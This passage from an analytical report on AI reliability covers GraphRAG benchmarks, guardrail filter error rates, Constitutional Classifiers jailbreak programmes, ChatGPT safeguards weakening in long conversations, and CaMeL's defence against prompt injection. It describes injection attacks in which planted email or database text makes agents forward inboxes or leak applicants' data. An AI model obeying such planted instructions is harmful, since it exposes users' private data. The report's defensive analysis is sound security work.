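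Answer order cannot explain all of Microsoft's original result, because the claim counts also showed that its method gave broader answers than plain retrieval. But a win rate from one judge, with the answers always in the same order, is weak evidence about which answer is better and no evidence about how often either method's answers are false.

### Which questions a graph helps with

Tests with known answers avoid this problem. Han and colleagues compared several designs on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles that often require facts from more than one article. Some questions have no answer in the articles, and the correct response is to say so. HippoRAG2, in the last column, uses a graph to choose passages but gives the model the original text. These are the shares answered correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

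| Question type | Plain retrieval | Local GraphRAG | Global GraphRAG | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Comparison | 57.6% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| Order in time | 30.7% | 50.6% | 53.3% | 49.9% |
| Unanswerable | 96.0% | 80.1% | 19.3% | 85.7% |
| All questions | 67.0% | 69.0% | 64.4% | 70.3% |

The graphs helped most with questions about time and hurt most with questions that had no answer. Global GraphRAG scored within three points of plain retrieval overall, but it responded wrongly to four out of five unanswerable questions. That error rate matters more than the overall score for a product that must not invent answers.

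Improving the graph did not fix this. Han and colleagues built the graph with GPT-4o instead of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and used a larger Llama model to answer. Local GraphRAG's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added rounds of search to plain retrieval.

Some of the graph's advantage came from giving the model more text. Local GraphRAG gave the model 9,770 tokens per question, and plain retrieval gave it 3,631. With the larger Llama model, plain retrieval scored 65.8% overall and GraphRAG scored 71.2%. When the researchers let plain retrieval fetch about as much text as GraphRAG, it scored 71.0%. On questions about time, the extra text raised plain retrieval's score from 25.7% to 43.7%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to GraphRAG's 49.1%.

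However, text length does not explain every gain. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven graph-based systems on old novels and medical guidelines. One of them, HippoRAG2, used only slightly longer prompts than plain retrieval, about 1,000 tokens against 900. On complex reasoning questions about the novels, it scored 53.4%, compared with 42.9% for plain retrieval with a reranker. On the same type of question about the medical guidelines, the scores were closer, at 62.0% and 58.6%. On simple factual questions, the two methods scored within two percentage points on both collections.

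The test may have favoured graphs, because Xiang and colleagues generated the questions from networks of linked facts they had extracted from the texts. Even so, not every graph system benefited. Microsoft's GraphRAG had the best score for summarising the novels and the worst for summarising the medical guidelines. On the guidelines, it also answered only 38.6% of simple factual questions correctly, compared with 64.7% for plain retrieval with a reranker. Knowing that a system uses GraphRAG is therefore not enough to tell how well it performs.

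### Incomplete graphs and unused evidence

Han and colleagues found that about 66% of the correct answers in each of two question sets appeared as entities in the graphs that GPT-4o-mini had extracted. When a system retrieved only relationships from the graph, without the original text, the retrieved material contained the answer for 39% of questions in one set and 32% in the other. With plain retrieval, it contained the answer for 89% and 87%.

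*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) also found that, when combined with vector search, a graph defined in advance gave consistently better results than graphs that software extracted from documents. Searching the predefined graph alone, without comparing meanings, put a correct result first only 13.8% of the time.

The effect of a graph also depends on where it enters the pipeline. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) reports separate ablations for two uses. Adding relationships from a graph to the prompt brought no consistent gain on any of the document collections, and often made answers less faithful to the documents. Using the graph to find more passages did help, but only when the ordinary search had missed something. Most of that benefit came from the single step of going from an entity to the passages that mention it, so the long chains of relations that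 distinguish graphs contributed little.

In a test at a scientific facility, *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) found that systems with a knowledge graph covered more of the essential points than those without. But the graph system that lacked a loop for correcting poor results had the highest hallucination rate of the five systems tested, 11.3% by the study's own measure. The graph seemed to help most with tracing causes and troubleshooting, though the paper presents this as a hypothesis for a larger test.

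*GRACE* (2026) tests whether a model answers from the graph or from its own memory by changing the evidence in the graph while keeping the model fixed. For example, if a company's prices change and the graph is updated, a model that answers from memory will keep quoting the old prices.

### Knowledge graphs in deployment

In 2024, LinkedIn reported the best-known result from real use. For about six months, its customer service team used a system that retrieves the relevant part of a knowledge graph for each query, and the median time to resolve an issue fell by 28.6%.

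This is field evidence about real staff and real customers' problems, which benchmarks cannot supply, but it is not an error rate. Suppose the system gives a wrong answer in one issue out of twenty. If the staff believe the answer and close the issue, the resolution time may even improve. If they notice the error, that issue takes longer, but the median will barely move because it is the time for the middle issue. The 28.6% figure is therefore compatible with a low or a high error rate. To measure the error rate, LinkedIn would have to sample the system's answers and have experts check them, as Cho and colleagues did with the Korean financial chatbot.

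*Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a newer system that answers questions about advertising. In an A/B test on live users, half of the traffic went to a version with graph-based retrieval. In a separate offline comparison, experts rated the graph version's answers better than the plain version's in 24.3% of cases, the same in 71.6% and worse in 4.1%.

Those ratings favour the graph, but they only compare the two versions. Two equally wrong answers would count as "the same", so the 71.6% could contain many errors or hardly any. Experts could estimate each version's error rate by grading a random sample of the answers that users received from it in the A/B test.

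## Guardrail filters: catch rates, false alarms and long conversations

Guardrail filters check the request or the model's draft, whereas retrieval and knowledge graphs change the information the model has when it writes. Unlike a rule that ordinary code enforces on every action, a filter built from a trained model sometimes misses harmful requests and blocks harmless ones, so a buyer needs to know both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

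### What the two rates do to real traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 blocked requests, 95 (8.7%) are harmful. If the vendor tested the same filter on a set in which half the requests were harmful, 99% of its blocks would be correct. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate on this traffic, while this filter is 99.0% accurate.

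*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the company's search for unsafe conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many unsafe conversations. Most filters allow this tradeoff because they score each request and let the operator set the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

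### Filters that make the same mistakes

Vendors often stack several filters and multiply their miss rates to estimate the combined miss rate. This estimate is too low if the filters tend to miss the same requests. For example, if filters A and B each miss 10% of harmful requests, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 1%. But if B misses 60% of the requests that A misses, the pair misses 6%.

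Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that see the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a joint rate of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

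Correlations of roughly this size occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Some filters were LLM judges, and one was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text.

| Pair of filters | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
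|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules that miss 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Each judge missed about half of what the other missed. This is partly because some actions are hard for any LLM to judge, though Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains. Judges from different vendors showed no clear advantage over judges from the same vendor, so a company can't assume that filters from two suppliers are independent.

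The rules came close to the multiplied figure, but the numbers are too small for Yang to consider their independence established. Independence also helps little if a filter is weak. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from an unfamiliar area, which included cloud systems and databases, compared with about 6% elsewhere. New rules for cloud systems then cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement that would add nothing to such a stack.

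A măsured miss rate also depends on how the vendor counts referrals. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only to a company that has someone to review the referrals.

Nobody was trying to defeat the filters in that test, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an older open model, Vicuna-7B, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The best safeguard cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another kind. Harmful topics that got past one safeguard also tended to get past others, often because the model was already more likely to discuss them.

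False alarms accumulate as filters are added, since any one of them can block a harmless request. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 2%. From the individual rates, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that their seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. It also let through more attacks than expected from the individual rates. One likely reason for both differences is that some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches the next one. Only a test of the whole stack could have given the right figures.

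### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published catch rates and false alarm rates for its own filters. These filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are LLMs trained to recognise requests and answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics that another model uses to generate the training examples.

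Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype filter by inviting 405 people to try to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that about 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

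The researchers then ran an ablation on a sample of prompts from the programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with both input and output filters. The output filter therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input filter.

A later version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and refused far less. Sharma and colleagues tested it on attack prompts made with techniques absent from the training data. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

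The researchers measured the added refusals in real use, but they measured the 95% catch rate on attack prompts they had generated, keeping only those that worked on a model without safety training. LLMs graded the answers. Real attackers may use methods that are easier or harder to catch. The 0.38-point increase in refusals is an average over all subjects. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would get more false alarms than this average implies.

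*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, screens every exchange by reading Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The developer measured the dependence between layers instead of assuming that they were independent. The probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier gave the best results.

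The researchers compared four systems. They counted a high-risk failure when one attack method obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk failures | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
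| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four failures on average, and would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes along the way. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme later did, so a clean result from one group of testers can't rule out success by another.

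Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% for the version published in 2025 to 0.05% for the new system. The paper's table lists 0.073% for the previous generation, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused harmless queries less often than the final one.

The 0.05% is the share of exchanges the filter flagged during a one-month shadow deployment, in which it judged real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that was wrongly flagged. It does not measure how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

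### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Filters tend to do best on prompts like those they were trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 collections of examples. Fomin measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. When Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

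Many collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, which helps explain the fall. A classifier trained on them can learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless without learning what an attack is. This shortcut fails on a customer's traffic, even though it works in an ordinary test.

Accuracy can fall much further. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on prompts from public collections (91.0%), but only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study.

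That comparison mixes the two error rates, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless and nearly all of the new ones were harmful. The published totals make it possible to separate them approximately:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
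| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard caught far fewer of the new attacks. LlamaGuard's accuracy also halved, but its catch rate hardly changed. It had always let most harmful prompts through, and its public score was higher because it correctly passed nearly all the harmless ones.

The ten models also failed on many of the same prompts. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of them misjudged. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been about 140 such prompts.

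Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to succeed, so the low scores do not estimate performance on ordinary traffic. The study also left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation tool, because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Such terms are one reason independent error rates for commercial guardrail products seem to be scarce. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against attacks on LLMs, says that existing evaluations often do not reflect the constraints of real operation.

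### When safeguards weaken during a conversation

Most of these tests judge one prompt or one exchange at a time. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation continued. Maria and Matt Raine had filed a wrongful-death lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

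OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes "a stack of layered safeguards", including safety training, classifiers that block replies, and referrals to crisis lines. It says the safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The post gives no rate for either failure.

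OpenAI soon announced another design change in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It would send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. In October the company published measurements of an updated GPT-5. A failure is a reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations. The last column gives the reduction in failures that the test scores imply.

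| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in failures, live traffic | Compliant replies on hard tests | Fall in failures, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The figures for live traffic are the best evidence here that a change to safeguards worked in deployment, but they are estimates of a relative change, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying failure rates. They also depend on OpenAI's ability to recognise sensitive conversations, so any it fails to detect may be missing from the rates both before and after the change.

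OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the cases in the hard tests as deliberately difficult, so these tests cannot supply the missing rates. The safety scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from deliberately difficult cases. For two of the three subjects, the hard tests suggest a larger improvement than OpenAI estimated in live use.

Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings, so even careful human grading leaves some doubt about what counts as a failure.

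OpenAI reported in October that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations on a new set of difficult examples. In May 2026, it reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. ChatGPT could now also keep short, temporary notes about serious risks from earlier conversations, since a request may look harmless without that context.

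The May post gives no starting rates, but the 50% rise in safe replies limits how high their share could have been before. Because that share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 67% if it rose by half, or 50% if it rose by 50 percentage points. The earlier system therefore failed on at least a third of those test conversations, only months after OpenAI had reported 95% reliability on a different set. Both figures can be accurate, because OpenAI designed the later test around risks that emerge gradually. A buyer who had seen only the 95% would not have known about that weakness.

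### What an average rate hides

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies to people in distress, 99,000 in short conversations and 1,000 in long ones. If 0.1% of the replies in short conversations and 5% of those in long ones are unsafe, there are 99 unsafe replies in the short conversations and 50 in the long ones. The average rate is about 0.15%, but about a third of the unsafe replies come from the long conversations, which contain only 1% of all replies.

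The average is even less informative for someone in a long conversation. If each reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, 20 replies will include at least one unsafe reply 64% of the time. The failures are probably not independent, because a model that has given one unsafe reply may go on to give more. Fewer conversations would then include an unsafe reply, but those that did would contain several. People who talk to a chatbot for hours about their distress may also be the most vulnerable to a bad answer.

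A developer can expose this problem by reporting failures per conversation and by length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes filters for Google's Gemini models, lists errors on short and long inputs separately. It also tests for false alarms on long inputs from random traffic, a type of data not used in training. The same separation would work for long conversations with a person in distress, although these differ from long inputs.

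### A filter only has to lower the risk

Developers rarely claim that their filters are perfect. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. On this view, it is unfair to reject a filter because it misses some attacks or because its misses overlap with another filter's. A second filter can still help despite the overlap. If filter A misses 10% of harmful requests and filter B misses 60% of those, adding B lowers the combined miss rate to 6% and stops four more of every 100 harmful requests.

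This is a good reason to install a filter if the false alarms are tolerable, but a weaker reason to call the product safe, because the remaining 6% may still be too high. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the stricter practice in fields such as aviation. If engineers cannot show that a component is reliable, they generally need another component to compensate for it, such as a guard whose checks they can strongly assure. An LLM filter with an unknown miss rate does not meet that standard because, like the model it guards, it has not been shown to be reliable.

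To show that a filter lowers risk in use, a company would have to compare harmful replies with and without it on the same kind of traffic. It can do this without leaving users unprotected by running a new filter in the background, as Anthropic did, and having experts judge both what the filter would have stopped and what it would have let through. It should sample long conversations separately. After launch, it should also track blocked users to see whether they get the answer by rewording the request.

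Finding the filter's misses takes the most work. In the example of 100,000 requests, the filter lets through 98,906, of which 5 are harmful. Experts who checked a random 1,000 of these would find no harmful requests about 95% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the filter misses nothing. A better approach is to check more of the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold or that a different kind of detector flagged, then weight the results to estimate the rate for all traffic. Some purely random checks are still needed to find harmful requests that scored low on the filter and that the other detector didn't flag.

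## CaMeL: a security property enforced by design

A company that relies on a filter has to keep looking for requests that the filter misses. For some kinds of failure, a different design can make that search unnecessary.

Suppose the housing association lets its assistant pay refunds but wants an officer to approve any refund above £200. It could instruct the model to follow this rule and test the model on 10,000 requests. Even if the model passed every time, the next tenant might find wording that gets a £900 refund without approval. Or the association could put the rule in the payment program, which would reject any refund above £200 that lacked an officer's approval. That program never reads the tenant's message, so the wording can't get around the limit. If the program is correct and every refund has to go through it, the limit holds for all requests, including those nobody tested.

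Testing is weakest when someone is trying to make the system fail. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that detecting 99% of these attacks is useless for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. One standard defence is the prepared statement, which fixes the command in advance so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites this defence as a precedent for AI agents.

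A design can also give a reason to expect a good test result to carry over to new inputs. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared several defences in a small test, and two let no attacks through. One was a prompt that told the model to ignore instructions in outside content, and the other was a gate that blocked high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. When the attacks were adapted to the defences, the model behind the gate tried to take the harmful action in 53% of cases, and the gate blocked every attempt. The prompt also kept working, but only because the model kept refusing, and the prompt stopped all 20 harmless tasks as well. Since the gate does not depend on how the model behaves but the prompt does, a company that changed its model would have to test the prompt again.

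### One email request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, which applies this approach to AI agents. In an example from Willison, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
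2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing email. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

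Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may alter the second model's output, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The planning model, which could have written such a step, never receives the instruction.

A cleverer attacker would tell the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the split between two models, which Willison had proposed in 2023, does not stop this attack. The program would run as planned but send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL adds the labels and policies to catch such cases. The address is labeled as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter holds the message until the user approves.

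### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, states the guarantee in two parts. First, control-flow integrity means that the agent takes only actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new action. Second, every action must satisfy the policies, which can depend on where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

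Neither part requires the second model to resist an attack, so both hold for attacks that nobody has tried. They do rest on four assumptions:

- The user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.
- The labels and policies are right.
- The interpreter tracks data correctly, and no action can bypass it.
- Users approve only the actions they should.

The third assumption does not fully hold for the published version of CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several gaps in its tracking. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the interpreter never labels the variable secret, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. A later step could send that value to anyone. Inserting untrusted text into a longer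 piece of text could also make it count as trusted.

Better engineering can close these gaps. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that rules out this class of flaw. Their agent can still deliberately mark untrusted data as acceptable when a task requires it. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts, both on the same task. The user had told the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking the file's origin does not help here, because the user had asked the agent to act on its contents.

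A plan can also satisfy control-flow integrity without preventing attacks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off, one task was to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool the agent used. Two attacks succeeded this way, although every action was in the plan.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that the agent resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. *CaMeLoT* adds software that checks the plan against such rules before any of it runs.

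The assumption about approvals may be the hardest to meet. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that people who constantly see approval requests may start agreeing to everything. A design of this kind can at least reduce the number of requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across a set of tasks, while one using FIDES, a design similar to CaMeL, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks. They assumed that people would reject every attack, so they did not measure how often a tired user would approve one.

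### False information inside an allowed plan

CaMeL does not guarantee that a summary of an email is true. The sender may have lied, the email may contain an instruction to summarise it misleadingly, or the second model may misread it. In each case the interpreter delivers the false summary, because showing the user a summary is an allowed action. Kolluri and colleagues say that this whole family of defences cannot rule out hallucinations or misinterpretations.

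False information can also steer the agent's actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' plans include steps for common obstacles, such as closing a cookie notice. If an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site. The click was in the plan, so control-flow integrity holds. Policies are little help because a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything.

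Keeping the planning model away from the data can create errors. In tests on industrial equipment records, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents fail to find data for the requested machine or dates and return data for a similar machine or period instead. The main agent's program, written before any data arrived, sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent might have caught it because it sees the data as it plans.

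### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual test for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and attacks hidden in the data. Three teams with competing designs have rerun CaMeL on it. Garby and colleagues used only the banking tasks, while *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) used tasks from all four types of account.

| Rerun | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
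|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | 0 of 588 | 37.5% | 69% with CaMeL's policies off |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% | 87.0% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |

In the *Kairos* test, 28.3% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. CaMeL stopped nearly all of these, but it also blocked more than half of the ordinary tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. All three teams had an interest in CaMeL doing badly on ordinary tasks, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the software to run it. The security figures also have a weakness, because Garby and colleagues counted only the 588 runs that finished, out of a planned 864.

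A benchmark can count attacks that the guarantee does not cover, so an attack success rate slightly above zero does not necessarily mean that the guarantee failed. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One involved the payment file described above. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

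Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind exaggerate how much security reduces an agent's usefulness. These comparisons count a task as failed if the secure agent needs a person's approval to finish it, but they let the undefended agent act without approval. A company that would not let an undefended agent send money unsupervised should compare CaMeL with an agent that asks for approval first.

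The loss in task completion may also shrink as models improve. On the industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without policies, and turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks in the banking test.

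### When several agents work together

A guarantee for each agent does not automatically cover a system of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent passes work to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

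The planning models of the first two agents never received the instruction. But the main agent pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model received the instruction and added the email to its plan. The data leaked even though each agent's own guarantee held.

The researchers then ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. The design made these remaining failures easy to explain and fix as a group, since they all used the same route from one agent to the next. The researchers closed that route by making agents pass untrusted data separately from their requests, and no attack succeeded after that.

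None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this as general resistance to prompt injection, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

### Use in released products

CaMeL seems to have remained a research system, but Microsoft has released FIDES, which labels data and checks each action against policies, much as CaMeL does. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats it as trusted, so a single omission can let an attack through even if the enforcement works correctly.

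Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Users have to switch it on, and it does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, so the protection would miss an instruction that a malicious colleague planted in one. Neither post reports an error rate from real use.

Google says that CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which reviews the actions that the browser's AI agent proposes. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only information about the proposed action, which should make it harder for a web page to manipulate. But the critic is itself a Gemini model, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee, and how often it approves harmful actions has to be measured, as with any other filter.

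### When an argument from design holds

Retrieval makes supporting documents available to a model but does not force the model to follow them, as Westlaw's misreading of *Robers* showed. In CaMeL, by contrast, an email cannot go out until the interpreter has checked it. An argument from design therefore holds only as far as the property it promises is:

1. precisely stated
2. enforced outside the model
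3. the property that users need.

The claim that a system "avoids hallucinations" fails the first condition if the seller's own executives use "hallucination" in different senses. An LLM filter fails the second because the filter is itself a model.

The LexisNexis check that cited cases exist could meet the first two conditions, because ordinary software can look up every citation in a database and remove any it does not find. If the check works as described, a lawyer worried about citing an invented case can rely on it. The check fails the third condition for a lawyer who also needs the cases to support what the answer says.

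Given its assumptions, CaMeL meets all three conditions for a user who fears that a stranger's email will make an assistant send out private files, but it fails the third for a user who needs accurate summaries. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES for an agent that has no privileged tools, where the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". Most legal research tools, search summaries and customer service chatbots fit this description, so their makers still have to measure how often the answers are wrong.

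## A hospital software vendor's published hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised an error rate of fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated, alleged that the figure was probably wrong, and reached a settlement with the company in September 2024. Neither side seems to have published a count of errors, so we can't tell from the dispute how accurate the software was. The case is still useful for working out how much evidence such a rate needs.

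### What Pieces sold and advertised

One patient's information can run to 6,000 pages, according to D Magazine. The software condenses it into a short summary inside the hospital's electronic record system. Hospital Management reported that the summaries are about 100 words long at Children's Health, a group of hospitals in North Texas. Doctors, nurses and case managers use them to hand over patients and plan discharges. If a summary wrongly said that a patient had stopped taking a blood thinner, the next doctor might act on it without opening the full record.

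Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. On 14 November, the company's *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) put the total at two million and the "observed" rate below 0.001%, one hundredth of the earlier limit.

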